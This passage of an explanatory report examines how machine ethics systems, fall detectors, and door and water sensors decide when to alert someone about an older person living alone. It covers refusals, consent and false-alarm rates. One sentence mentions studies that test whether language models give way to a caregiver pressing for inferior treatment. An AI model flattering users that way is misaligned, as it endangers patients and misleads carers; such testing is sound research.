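The Andersons designed EthEl for medicines, so applying it to check-ins is only an illustration. Suppose the 82-year-old woman with the assistant in her kitchen says at 2 pm, "Stop asking me." Asking again might do a little good but would go against her wishes, while stopping would do no immediate harm. The scores are roughly those of the comfort drug, (0, 1, −2) for asking again and (0, −1, 2) for stopping, so the assistant should accept her refusal. She has also just shown that she is awake and able to speak, which is a good reason not to alert anyone.

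The method fails when the question goes unanswered. A doctor can estimate how quickly harm develops after a missed dose, counting from when the dose was due. After a missed check-in, the harm could range from none, if she is in the garden, to death. If she has fallen, the harm began when she fell, which could be any time since anyone last heard from her.

Whatever the designer enters will be wrong for most of these situations. If she enters the worst case, with maximum harm after an hour on the floor, the harm score reaches 1 after 30 minutes, and the daughter gets an alert half an hour after every question her mother misses while in the bath. If the designer enters the usual case, which is no harm, nobody ever gets an alert. An average doesn't help either. If one missed check-in in a hundred follows a serious fall, the average harm score is 0.02, which rounds to zero on a whole-number scale.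 The program needs the probability that a missed check-in means something is wrong, and a later section covers how some systems estimate it.

Edith's refusal causes harm because she goes without the drug. Refusing a question does no harm in itself, and only removes a chance to discover an emergency with some other cause. Edith also refuses just one dose, while "stop asking me" covers future questions too. If the program counts each later silence as a new refusal, it will eventually alert someone, even though the woman asked for that silence.

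### Who should set the scores

The philosopher Misselhorn (2019) argues in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* that the Andersons asked the wrong people, and that the values should come from those who have to live with the decisions, meaning older people, their relatives and their carers. She adds that three duties are too few, because they leave out privacy and dignity and don't separate physical health from mental well-being. She also objects that the rule is the same for everyone. In her example, a robot must decide how often, and how obtrusively, to intervene when someone isn't moving. A person afraid of collapsing might welcome the intervention, while another might find it infuriating.

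Misselhorn proposes a robot that learns how its user ranks her values by asking her about a series of scenarios, and keeps adjusting as she reacts to its decisions. This suits check-ins well, because she could choose her own balance between being left alone and being safe. But her choice in a hypothetical scenario may differ from what she wants after a fall, so if she can answer, the robot should still ask her then.

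Hooker and Kim doubt that anyone's intuitions are a sound basis for machine ethics. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's judgements, and research suggesting that ethicists do no better than others. They admit that this research compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. The Andersons and Berenz have some evidence for their approach. They put 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas to five ethicists, whose answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, and 60% of the questions came from cases used in training.

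Anderson and Anderson also reply that ethicists are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other, and that machines should not decide at all where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that making no choice is itself a choice. This is a serious problem for check-ins because, when the woman doesn't answer, doing nothing is one of the two options in dispute. The device could pass the decision to a human, but that means notifying someone, which is the other option.

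Hooker and Kim also dispute the −2 for autonomy. In their view, an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what she plans to do. Edith may prefer that her doctor doesn't find out, but that preference doesn't count as a plan. If the report led to a loss of privileges, it could violate her autonomy, unless she had given informed consent beforehand with realistic alternatives available.

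This account is too narrow for a family home, though it may suit an institution with clear rules about who acts on a report. Louis, whose relatives took away his walking sticks, can expect reports about his falls to lead to more restrictions, even if nobody has announced any. The account also leaves out the patient's loss of privacy when she wants to prevent the report itself. Hooker and Kim's formal rule, which allows notification if the patient "has given informed consent", has no term for a patient who later changes her mind.

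### What the public would let a robot do

Vanderelst and Willems tried to derive the rules from public opinion. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and kept 223 American respondents after removing those who failed attention checks or whose location was doubtful. Respondents read about Annie, who refuses a medicine that would prevent an episode of illness. The story had eight versions, each with a different non-fatal condition. The researchers graded the conditions' severity with published disability weights, on which 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. The weights ranged from 0.003 to 0.778. For each version, respondents marked which of 12 robot actions they would permit. Six of the actions intruded on Annie's privacy, for instance by informing her doctor, and six on her autonomy, up to physically restraining her.

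Respondents also ranked the actions in each group by how badly they violated privacy or autonomy. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 if the rankings have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical), was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. An alert discloses information, and respondents disagreed considerably about which disclosures are worst. They did not agree much more about what to permit. More than 75% gave the same answer in only about half of the combinations of action and condition.

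From the areas of agreement, Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules:

- The robot should always repeat its request.
- It should never restrain the patient.
- It should always take some action if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
- If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
- It should never constrain the patient's autonomy if the condition is less severe.

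The fourth rule resembles EthEl's, since both allow a report once the potential harm is great enough. But the most severe conditions included acute schizophrenia and severe depression, and the story did not mention whether Annie had capacity. Some respondents may have approved of telling her doctor because they doubted her judgement, in which case the rule would not apply to a competent person at equal risk.

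The median age of the survey's respondents was 34 and the oldest was 67, so almost none were old enough to need such a robot. That may explain the first rule, "always repeat the request," which would have an assistant ignore someone who has told it to stop asking. Respondents did not think that repeating a request violated autonomy, while the older people in the ACCOMPANY focus groups complained of nagging. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found a similar division when it asked about a care-home resident who ignores a robot's reminder to attend therapy. Every group wanted the robot to accept the refusal in the end, but all except the residents wanted it to try to motivate the resident first.

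People also judge machines and humans differently. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues at the University of Helsinki had people judge a fictional nurse whom the chief physician had told to medicate a patient against his will. According to Medical Xpress' *Can robots have morals?* (2022), people accepted the decision to disobey from both human and robot nurses, but accepted forced medication only from a human. This suggests that they would want a human to decide what happens after a robot calls for help. It doesn't show that they would object to the call itself, because an alert is much less intrusive than forced medication. In one version the patient died that night of an unrelated illness, and people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot. If people blame robots less, a provider needs to name the person who answers for a robot's decisions.

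Judgements also depend on who owns the robot. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, asked in an online poll whether a care robot should bring a drink to Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. It asked the same about junk food for Jack, who is 42 and severely obese. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses. More than three quarters said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Nearly half of those who answered "always" when the patient owned the robot switched to "never" when someone else did. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

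This matters for home monitoring because a daughter or a provider often owns the device. Ownership may entitle the daughter to decide what the device fetches, or to take it away, but it is a poor reason to let the device report on her mother, because the information is about her mother.

### Later systems and language models

The Andersons continued the work with Vincent Berenz in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), which describes versions for a simulated and a real robot. The inputs in their slides include "persistent immobility" and "no interaction" as well as refused medicine, which brings the system closer to a check-in. However, these two inputs record only that the person hasn't moved or interacted, not why.

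Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) address part of that problem in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. In their simulation, a resident snoozes a medicine reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report this, log it for a care worker who reviews the records several times a week, or remind the resident again. It represents well-being as a range of possible outcomes with different probabilities, and the range shifts towards worse outcomes as doses are missed or if the medicine is important. It counts each further reminder as a greater loss of autonomy than the last, and a report as a loss equal to disobeying the resident.

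The robot normally follows fixed rules, one of which forbids it to disobey the resident. It may break a rule only if similar cases judged by an expert support doing so and it fits the robot's "character". The character consists of three adjustable settings, which are the weight given to autonomy, the weight given to well-being and the level of risk the robot will take. This improves on EthEl's single rule for everyone, and the robot can cite the cases behind a decision. But a single care practitioner judged all the cases, and somebody still has to choose the settings. If the daughter chooses them, they may reflect her worries rather than her mother's wishes. The probabilities still depend on a known medicine and a count of missed doses, so they can't be applied to an unanswered question.

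Researchers have since started to test language models on related problems. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scores models' answers about dementia care on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer calls for an individual assessment and whether it warns against using a measure mainly to relieve staff shortages. The scoring is a little like EthEl's, but it grades advice a model has already given, whereas EthEl uses its scores to choose an action. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a simulated caregiver presses for a particular treatment, sometimes an inferior one, to test whether the model gives way. The equivalent in home monitoring is a daughter who tells the assistant to keep asking even though her mother has told it to stop. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) deals with models that control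 a robot directly.

These studies test how models behave and do not extend the Andersons' method of learning an explicit rule from agreed cases, but a designer could combine the two approaches. EthEl had no way to find out what a person meant by "stop", but a designer could use a language model to ask the woman whether she wants to end the questions, the sensing or the reports. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that systems that learn only from examples, including tuned language models, lose consistency and predictability. The designer could therefore leave the decision to alert someone to a written rule that the woman has seen and can change.

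## Fall detectors and the seconds allowed for cancelling an alert

If a smartwatch with fall detection registers a hard fall and the wearer then lies still, it phones the emergency services unless she cancels within a few seconds. The manufacturer has set this rule in advance for everyone, and silence counts as permission to call. A woman who lies still for a minute and a half after a fall will therefore get an ambulance, even if she has told her family that she never wants one.

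### How a detector recognises a fall

A worn detector contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes. Software combines the readings into one magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), which is the same whichever way the device is turned. At rest the magnitude is 1 g, the pull of gravity. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, describe a fall as a second of falling, a second of impact and then a period of rest on the floor. Their software examines stretches of between 3 and 60 seconds, moving along the recording one second at a time. It ignores any stretch without a peak above 1.4 g where the impact should be. It scores the others from 0 to 1 for how closely they resemble a fall, and raises an alarm when a score passes a set threshold.

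However, falls and ordinary movements can produce similar peaks in acceleration. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, treat peaks below 1.8 g as typical of walking, those from 1.8 to 2.5 g as typical of movements such as climbing stairs, and higher ones as hard impacts. They found that some real falls peak in the middle range. Someone who slides slowly down the bathroom wall may produce no bigger a jolt than when she climbs stairs. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, also report that systems on phones and watches still have difficulty detecting soft falls.

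A wall-mounted radar can detect a fall without a jolt. According to *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies*, these units usually send out radio waves at 60 to 64 GHz, with a wavelength of about 5 mm, and measure how long the echoes take to return. The echoes produce a cloud of points that moves with the person. Because the cloud is sparse and noisy, one system described in *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* reconstructs it before working out the person's pose, which it uses to decide whether she has fallen. Kiplinger reports that one radar unit, Vayyar Care, can also flag someone who has been on the floor too long, even if the fall was too gentle to set off an alarm.

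The radar covers only the room it is in, so it misses a fall on the garden path or in a bathroom without a unit. A worn detector goes wherever its wearer goes, but only if she puts it on. One person over 90 in Fleming and Brayne's Cambridge study took off their alarm pendant for the night, put it on the bedside table, and then lost their balance while undressing. They lay on the floor until morning, when they managed to call through the doorbell intercom to someone delivering a newspaper. That pendant had only a button, but an automatic detector left on the table would have missed the fall too.

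In the Cambridge study, there were 141 falls in which a person with an alarm was alone and unable to get up, and in 113 of these they did not use it to call for help. Some couldn't, or thought they couldn't. One man's pendant had stopped working after a power cut, and he waited a couple of hours for his carer. A woman who fell on the pavement outside her flat assumed that her alarm wouldn't work there and didn't try it. Others decided against calling, including one who wanted to get up unaided and found it annoying to need help. An automatic detector would call for both groups, and the cancel window is supposed to let the second group, who didn't want the call, stop it.

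### How often the alarm is right

Researchers have tested most detectors on staged falls. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults*, reviewed 243 studies and found only 21 that tested a system on people aged 65 or over in real-world or partly real-world conditions. Real falls are hard to collect because recording 100 of them takes an estimated 100,000 days of monitoring. Manufacturers face the same difficulty. Google spent a week in Los Angeles directing stunt doubles, who fell in different ways while wearing its watch.

 

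Staged falls can make a detector look much better than it is. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola and colleagues trained six methods on 465 staged falls and tested them on 150 real ones. Three caught 95% to 99% of the staged falls but only 24% to 37% of the real ones. They had learned what a staged fall looks like and missed real falls that looked different. Training on real falls helped a great deal, and the most sensitive method then caught 89%.

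Field studies show that it is hard to catch most falls without raising constant false alarms. In *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016) had 62 residents in Boston wear a detector on a pendant for six months. The device caught 17 of the 89 falls that staff recorded, and 111 of its 128 alarms were false. That is fewer than two false alarms per resident over the six months, but the device missed about four falls in five. Staff counted anyone they unexpectedly found on the floor as having fallen, which would include slow slides. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been falls from which the resident got up before anyone came.

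An older prototype had the opposite problem, too many false alarms. In *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* (2014), 16 older people wore a detector for a total of 15,500 hours. It caught 12 of their 15 falls but raised a false alarm about once every 20 hours. That is roughly 760 false alarms, or more than 60 for every fall it caught. A change in the analysis halved the rate, which would still leave more than 30 for every fall caught. Because falls are so rare, even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. *TaFall* (2026), a study of a detector based on heat sensing, notes that a 2% false-alarm rate can mean dozens of needless alerts a day.

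A designer can catch more falls by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. In the 2025 study, Aderinola and colleagues compared methods on 124 real falls. At the standard threshold, the best method caught 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour. At a much lower threshold, it caught 94% with 3.41 false alarms an hour. They also chose thresholds by assuming how much worse a missed fall is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the method catches 78% of falls with 0.48 false alarms an hour, and if a missed fall is ten times as bad, it catches 89% with 1.68. The recordings lasted only 20 minutes each and all contained a fall, so the rates on an ordinary day may differ. How much worse a missed fall is than a false alarm is a value judgement, and the wearer, who has to live with the false alarms, doesn't usually get to make it.

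The evidence is weakest for people with dementia, who are the most likely to be left on the floor. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found 13 relevant studies, six of which tested only healthy adults imitating falls or the movements of people with dementia. One exception, a three-month pilot in a Turkish nursing home where most residents had dementia, compared 13 residents who had a radar unit with 13 who did not. The one fall in the radar group set off an alert, while staff discovered the two falls in the other group only afterwards. The result is encouraging, but a single detected fall is very little evidence of accuracy.

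### What the Apple Watch does after a hard fall

Ambulance services would soon be overwhelmed if every false alarm went straight to them. Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025) reports that control-room staff in Bavaria put the false-alarm rate at over 90% for automatic emergency calls, which include those triggered by accidents as well as falls. People also set off alarms by mistake. In *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, 216 Czech users triggered 4,409 alarms, nearly all by pressing a button. More than half were accidental, and only about one in six needed the monitoring centre to intervene.

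The cancel window filters out many false alarms by asking the wearer first. Apple's current support page sets out the sequence for its watch:

1. After a hard fall, the watch taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert.
2. She can call the emergency services with a slider, or dismiss the alert by tapping "Close" or "I'm OK".
3. If she doesn't reply but the watch detects that she is moving, it keeps waiting and does not call anyone automatically.
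4. If she has been immobile for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown, with taps and an increasingly loud alert. She can still tap "Cancel".
5. When the countdown ends, the watch calls the emergency services, plays a message saying that it has detected a hard fall, and gives her coordinates.
6. It also sends her location to her emergency contacts.

If the call has already gone through, Apple tells the wearer to stay on the line until a responder answers, then explain that she doesn't need help. She can still refuse help after the countdown, but a person hears the refusal and decides what to do.

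For someone who has collapsed, the rule works well. *Wearable saving lives*, by Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, describes a person whose heart stopped when nobody was there. Their smartwatch detected the fall and alerted the emergency services and their contacts, and they recovered with no brain damage. One case can't show how often this happens, but a person in cardiac arrest can't press a button and needs help quickly.

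The rule does much less to prevent long lies on the floor, since many people who can't get up are awake and only slightly hurt. As long as such a person keeps moving, the watch waits for her to answer. She can use it to call for help, but so could most of the Cambridge participants with pendants. If she is too confused to reply, her movements may stop the watch from calling for her.

The cancel window also means that each false alarm prompts the wearer to confirm she is all right. At 0.35 false alarms an hour, that would happen five or six times in a 16-hour day. The woman with the kitchen assistant was getting three questions a day when she told it to stop. At the more sensitive setting she would get about 55, and each one she missed while lying still could bring an ambulance. Commercial watches may well raise fewer false alarms than these research methods, but every manufacturer has to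 balance false alarms against missed falls.

### What "I'm fine" proves

A tap on "I'm OK" shows that somebody touched the screen in time. The wearer is probably conscious and able to use a hand, but she may still be unable to stand, have no memory of what happened or have a head injury. A person with concussion may answer a simple question while still confused about the fall, and some serious head injuries cause few symptoms at first.

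Fleming and Brayne describe a woman whose carer found her on the floor, confused. She thought she had set off her alarm, but she hadn't. If a device had asked her whether help was coming, she might sincerely have said yes. Her answer would have been good evidence that she was awake, but not that help was coming.

Even so, a detector should not ignore these replies. When there are 60 false alarms for every detected fall, nearly everyone who taps "I'm OK" is telling the truth, and overruling them would mostly send help to people who don't need it. It would also reverse the legal presumption that an adult has capacity, based only on a jolt to the wrist. But accepting every reply is risky too, because someone who dismisses a false alarm every day or two may do it out of habit on the day she really falls.

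A better approach is to accept the cancellation and then check, for example with radar, whether she has got up. If she hasn't, the device could ask once more after ten minutes, or an operator could call and ask what happened and whether she can stand. Open questions are more useful than a button because a confused person is less likely to answer them convincingly by reflex. If she can't explain where she is, soft paternalism supports sending someone to look. If she says that she is on the kitchen floor, is resting before she tries again and wants no visitors, the operator knows that her refusal is genuine, and an alert would be hard paternalism.

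A person who says "I'm fine" may also mean that they don't want an ambulance. The Cambridge woman who didn't press her pendant for fear of hospital spent a quarter of an hour shuffling to an armchair instead. Apple's alert would offer her only the emergency services, so if she wanted a neighbour she would have to dismiss it and phone him herself. Other services connect the wearer to a person first. YourStride's *The automatic fall detection on my watch is too sensitive* explains that the company's alarm watch gives the wearer 20 seconds to cancel with a button, then calls its monitoring team. The window is shorter than Apple's countdown, but missing it matters less because she can tell the team whom she wants.

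### Radar alerts in Nanjing and Wuxi

Radar units in Chinese cities commonly send alerts to a local worker or call centre. According to the Chinese news report *智能门锁、用水检测预警 科技助力守护老人居家安全* (冀, 2026), the Daijiaxiang neighbourhood of Nanjing has installed radar for 87 very old residents who live alone, and has helped three of them after falls. When one resident fell in the bathroom and couldn't stand, a social worker got the alert on her phone and reached the flat within minutes.

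The system clearly worked for these three people, but the figures don't show how accurate it is because they leave out the falls the radar missed and the visits that turned out to be unnecessary. About a third of older people living at home fall each year, so one would expect nearly 30 of the 87 to fall in a full year, though most would probably get up without help. A similar programme in Xiamen covers nearly 4,500 people and has found and helped seven after falls, about a twentieth of the Nanjing rate. The gap could reflect how long the devices have been in place, who has them or how falls are counted, so neither total is a measure of performance.

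The Xiamen programme also raises the question of whose agreement counts. A 78-year-old man there, who has had difficulty walking since childhood polio, got sensors in his living room and by his bed after a community survey. The account mentions his family's consent but not his own. If he later tells the sensors to stop, his family may feel that the decision was never his to make.

A case in Wuxi shows how much can depend on the people who respond. 林 and 乐 (2026), in *AI打开养老新世界*, describe what happened in the early hours of 16 February 2026 at the home of a woman they call Grandma Li:

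| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:10 am | The radar unit reports that she has left her bed. An operator responds within three seconds, sees that nobody is near the device and phones her three times without an answer. |
| 1:15 am | The operator phones her family, who set off for her home. |
| 1:26 am | The family report that she has slipped in the living room and has grazes. |
| 1:29 am | The operator calls an ambulance. |

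The radar detected only that she was out of bed, not that she had fallen, and the operator became concerned only when she didn't answer the phone. The calls gave her about five minutes to cancel the alert. If she had answered and said she was making tea, nobody would have come. But someone who leaves her phone by the bed when she goes to the toilet would get the same visit, and she might get many over a year. The next section covers alerts of this kind, which rely on inactivity or silence rather than a detected fall.

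The five minutes gave a human time to weigh the evidence, which a watch can't do, but would have been far too long if Grandma Li's heart had stopped. An Apple Watch, though, might not have called anyone for her if she had been moving about on the floor.

### A longer delay or an off switch

The ACCOMPANY focus groups thought Louis should be able to choose how long the robot waited before reporting a fall, but not turn the reports off. Apple, by contrast, lets wearers turn fall detection off or limit it to workouts, but its support page lists no setting for a longer countdown. YourStride customers can also turn automatic detection off in their account settings.

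A delay and an off switch suit people who object to different things. A delay would spare Louis most of the visits he objects to. If he had only an off switch, he would have to give up the alert for a fall that leaves him on a cold floor all afternoon. A short, fixed window can therefore reduce safety by pushing people like him to turn off the alerts entirely. But a delay doesn't help someone who has understood the risk and doesn't want strangers in her home at all. It only postpones the visit she has refused, so a provider that offers her nothing else is still overriding her.

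Providers should offer both, and suggest the delay first. The length of the delay should depend on what the device can detect. A person who is completely still may have minutes to live, which justifies a window of seconds. For someone who is moving but remains on the floor, most of the danger builds more slowly, and she could reasonably choose ten or twenty minutes. Apple's rule already has the short window for stillness, but it sets no limit on the wait for a person who keeps moving. A wrist sensor may be unable to tell whether she is on the floor or in a chair, and a radar unit in the room could help with that.

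Wearers also need a real choice about whether fall detection is on. Apple turns it on automatically for people aged 55 and over who have entered their age, so some wearers have never decided to have it. Others may disable it by accident. According to Apple's guide, if the wearer turns off a separate setting called wrist detection, the watch won't call the emergency services automatically even after a hard fall. The wearer's daughter may still assume that her mother hasn't fallen because no call has come. If a service runs through an online account and the daughter has the password, she can switch detection back on after her mother has switched it off.

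Telling the daughter that detection is off would correct her mistake, but it would also disclose something about the wearer. When the wearer switches detection off, the device could explain that her contacts still expect it to call and ask whether she would like to tell them herself.

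## Alerts triggered by silence: door sensors and water meters in Chinese cities

Several Chinese cities run systems that send an alert when a front door has stayed shut, or a water meter has hardly moved, for longer than a set time. Unlike a fall detector, the software doesn't have to recognise a fall. A stroke, a fever and a broken hip all stop people from going out and running the tap, so one sensor can pick up all three. It can also send a false alarm when someone is away, such as for a week at a daughter's flat.

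### Hefei's doors and Putuo's water meters

Community workers in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, used to check on older residents by looking at their curtains. This didn't work for people on high floors, whose windows the workers couldn't see, or for people who lived far apart. In the second half of 2025 the city began offering door sensors and electricity monitoring to older people with particular difficulties, and in 2026 it extended the scheme to everyone over 80. 冀 reports that the platform sends a lower-level warning if the door hasn't opened or closed for 24 hours and a higher-level one after 48. Other signs, such as abnormal electricity use, can set off a separate "combined" warning. The warnings go to the person's children and to community workers. The scheme covers more than 13,100 people, including those with electricity monitoring or connected smoke detectors.

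Over 600 elderly people live alone in Hefei's Luyang district, and most are 80 or older. According to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026), door sensors and smoke detectors there produce about a dozen alerts a day, which works out to about one per home every 50 days. Family members, community workers and community officials make up a three-tier response.

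On 15 June 2026 the system reported that Dong Xuehua, who lives alone in Luyang, had not used her door for more than 48 hours. Community workers phoned her several times, got no answer and went straight to her flat. They later learned from her relatives that she was in hospital with a lung complaint. The alert was right in that she was ill, but she was already being treated, and calling her relatives earlier would have made the visit unnecessary.

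Shanghai's Putuo district monitors water use instead. If a household uses less than ten litres in a day, the call centre phones the resident. If it can't reach her, it asks her family and the neighbourhood committee to check on her. The centre received 953 of these alerts in one month in autumn 2026. The main causes were travel, temporary stays with children and urgent hospital admissions.

The district's civil affairs bureau told local political advisers in May that it was monitoring the water meters of 857 households (上海市普陀区民政局, *对区政协十五届六次会议第156038号提案的答复*, 2026). If the number was still about the same in autumn, each home set off an alert on roughly 3.7% of days. The true rate may well be lower, because Shanghai planned smart water meters for another 20,000 households during the year (上海市民政局, *2026年上海民政工作要点*, 2026), and some of those may be in Putuo.

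The clearest published results come from a scheme on a Hong Kong housing estate. Sensors in more than 100 homes alert relatives and volunteers after 48 hours without door movement, according to The Standard's *Smart door sensors offer safety net against lonely deaths*. The volunteers phone first, then visit and ask the neighbours, and refer unresolved cases to the Housing Department. By 30 June the scheme had produced 226 alerts, and every resident was safe. Most had gone into hospital unexpectedly or had travelled without telling anyone. If 1.3% of such alerts meant that someone was in danger at home, the chance of finding no such case in 226 alerts would be only about one in twenty. The true figure is therefore probably lower, although a few frequent travellers may have caused many of the alerts, which would make the estimate less certain.

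These systems are also slow. If a woman gets home at six on Monday evening and falls an hour later, she will have been on the floor for 23 hours when a Hefei sensor sends its first warning, and for 47 hours when it sends its second. A door sensor can keep her from lying there for a week but can't prevent a long lie. In the article by 林 and 乐, Chen Xu, a sociologist at Wuhan University, similarly says that monitoring everyday activity is less intrusive than a wearable device, but that help for a heart attack or stroke may come too late.

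An emergency can also go unnoticed when a visitor or a leak is mistaken for the resident's activity. A neighbour who looks in and leaves resets the door sensor. Guangzhou builds a separate model of each home's usual water and electricity use, and one of these models flagged two hours of continuous water use in a 76-year-old's flat as unusual. The resident was staying with relatives, and a bathroom tap was dripping. Under a fixed limit like Putuo's, a steady drip could push the daily total above ten litres, and the flat would look occupied and normal even if the resident were unconscious.

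### Agreeing to it and getting out of it

冀 describes who qualifies for the Hefei scheme, but not how people agree to it or leave it. A study of another device in the city, the fall detector, gives some idea of how people leave in practice. For *Built-Environment Barriers to Fall-Detection Sensors in Urban Smart Eldercare*, Zhao, Xu and Cheng (2026) spent about six weeks visiting care centres, officials and some older people's homes. Some residents had refused the detectors because they worried about privacy. Others saw the indicator light, concluded that the device was using up electricity and unplugged it.

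Someone who unplugs a sensor to save electricity isn't necessarily asking for the monitoring to end, and may not realise that she has ended it. A dead door sensor could be mistaken for a door that has stayed shut, because neither produces a signal. To make the difference detectable, the sensor has to send regular messages showing that it still works, and somebody has to act when they stop (a later section describes what happened when nobody restored a broken connection).

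Shanghai's policy gives the resident's wishes more explicit weight. 上海市民政局's *特殊困难老年人居家安全关爱服务行动方案（2024—2027年）* (2024) tells districts to install smart water meters for everyone in the target group who is willing, and to draw up a plan for each person that fully respects their wishes. It also aims to cover at least 60% of these households by the end of 2027. That leaves room for many people to refuse, but officials short of 60% will have a reason to press those who do.

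In Putuo, the call centre regularly phones people who don't want smart devices instead, according to 上海市普陀区民政局's *对区政协十五届六次会议第156016号提案的答复* (2026). This is a good alternative for someone who dislikes sensors, but not for the woman with the kitchen assistant, who is tired of questions and may not mind a sensor on her door.

Guangzhou's civil affairs bureau told 林 and 乐 that its scheme is voluntary and that some older people worry about the data it collects. Deng Yong, a health law specialist at Beijing University of Chinese Medicine, told them that informed consent is hard to put into practice, partly because many older people struggle with digital services. He added that the rules still don't settle who may exercise data rights for people who can no longer manage their own affairs.

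A water meter is unusual because the resident can't unplug it, and the water company needs the reading to bill her. If she asks for the monitoring to stop, the company can stop passing daily figures to a call centre, but it will still read the meter. She can't check whether the reports have stopped, so the provider should confirm to her that they have.

The organisers in Hong Kong answer privacy concerns by pointing out that their sensors record only whether the door has opened, which is far less than a camera would collect. Still, volunteers from the estate learn from an alert that a resident hasn't been out for two days, or that she has gone away, and some people would prefer their neighbours not to know either of these things.

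### How much a shut door proves

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that a woman who lives alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious event at home on any given day. Her door stays shut on 5% of ordinary days and on 95% of days with an emergency. A call centre also phones her every day, and she fails to answer on 10% of ordinary days and 95% of emergency days. Over 100,000 such days, or 1,000 similar women for 100 days each, the signals would divide up as follows:

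| Signal | Emergency days | Ordinary days | Chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Door shut | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Door shut, call unanswered | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Door shut, call answered | 5 | 4,495 | 0.1% |

Most days with a shut door are ordinary, even though the door is 19 times as likely to stay shut on an emergency day. There are 999 ordinary days for every emergency, and the door stays shut on 5% of them, or about 50. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds of an emergency start at 1 to 999. The shut door multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, giving about 0.019, or a probability of 1.9%. An unanswered call multiplies them by another 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, giving about 0.18, or a probability of 15%. If she answers, the probability falls back almost to where it started.

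If a visit is worth making when the chance of an emergency is above 2%, then up to 49 needless visits are acceptable for each one that finds somebody in trouble. Visiting because of a shut door alone would mean about 53 needless visits for each useful one, slightly over that limit, but visiting only when a call also goes unanswered reduces this to five or six.

Now suppose she cancels the daily call. When her door stays shut, the system can't distinguish a quiet weekend from a broken hip. It puts the probability of an emergency at 1.9%, just below the threshold, so nobody visits in either case. Of the 95 emergencies in which the door stayed shut, 90 would have led to a visit with the daily call, and none would without it.

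A small change in the numbers can change the outcome. If her door stayed shut on 4% of ordinary days instead of 5%, the probability would be 2.3% and somebody would visit every time. Nobody knows one woman's rates to within a percentage point, so a provider shouldn't tell her that the calculation is conclusive.

Lowering the threshold so that a shut door alone triggers a visit would bring people to her home about 19 times a year, compared with about twice a year when she was taking the calls, even though she has asked for less attention.

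A much better option is to phone her only when the door has stayed shut. In this example, if she misses a call on a day when her door has opened, the chance of an emergency is about 0.05%, far too low to justify a visit, so calls on those days don't affect who gets one. Without them, the provider would phone her about 19 times a year instead of 365 and still make the same visits. Putuo and the Hong Kong volunteers already work this way, calling only after a period of silence. The woman in the kitchen could get the same arrangement, with no questions on any day when she has opened her front door.

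If she doesn't want even those calls, the provider can tell a holiday from an emergency in other ways. The Hong Kong organisers encourage residents to report their travel plans. A neighbour with a key might agree to knock. The provider could also wait 48 hours instead of 24, as Hefei does before it sends its higher-level warning. Fewer people who are well stay in that long, so the silence is stronger evidence of an emergency, but if she has fallen, she would spend another day on the floor.

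### Where the example is too optimistic

The 15% figure assumes that the door and telephone signals are independent, given whether there is an emergency. On an ordinary day, for example, a woman whose door has stayed shut must be no more likely to miss the call than a woman who has been out shopping. The alerts in Hefei, Putuo and Hong Kong suggest that this assumption is wrong. Someone who is staying with her son doesn't open her own door or answer her landline, and Dong Xuehua's hospital stay stopped both of her signals.

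If people miss half of all calls on ordinary days when the door is shut, the chance of an emergency after an unanswered call falls from 15% to 3.5%. If they miss four in five, it falls to 2.2%, and the unanswered call adds almost no information beyond the door sensor. A mobile phone the resident carries would therefore be more useful than a landline. Calling relatives before anyone sets out would also help, since they often know where she is.

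A daily risk of 1 in 1,000 is also high, because it amounts to a serious event about every three years. Even for men aged 85 and over who lived alone, the San Francisco figures imply a daily risk of about 1 in 3,000. With the other numbers unchanged, a shut door would then mean a 0.6% chance of an emergency, and a shut door with an unanswered call nearly 6%. This lower daily risk fits the Hong Kong results better. For most residents, a shut door alone therefore probably doesn't justify a visit under a 2% threshold, but a shut door followed by an unanswered call may, provided the person isn't away.

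### Whether dropping out is a warning sign

So far, the woman's cancellation has only removed a source of information, but it might also be evidence about her health. If people tend to withdraw from monitoring when they are getting ill, her instruction to stop should raise the estimate above 1.9%. The closest evidence comes from patients who send readings to a hospital from home and then stop.

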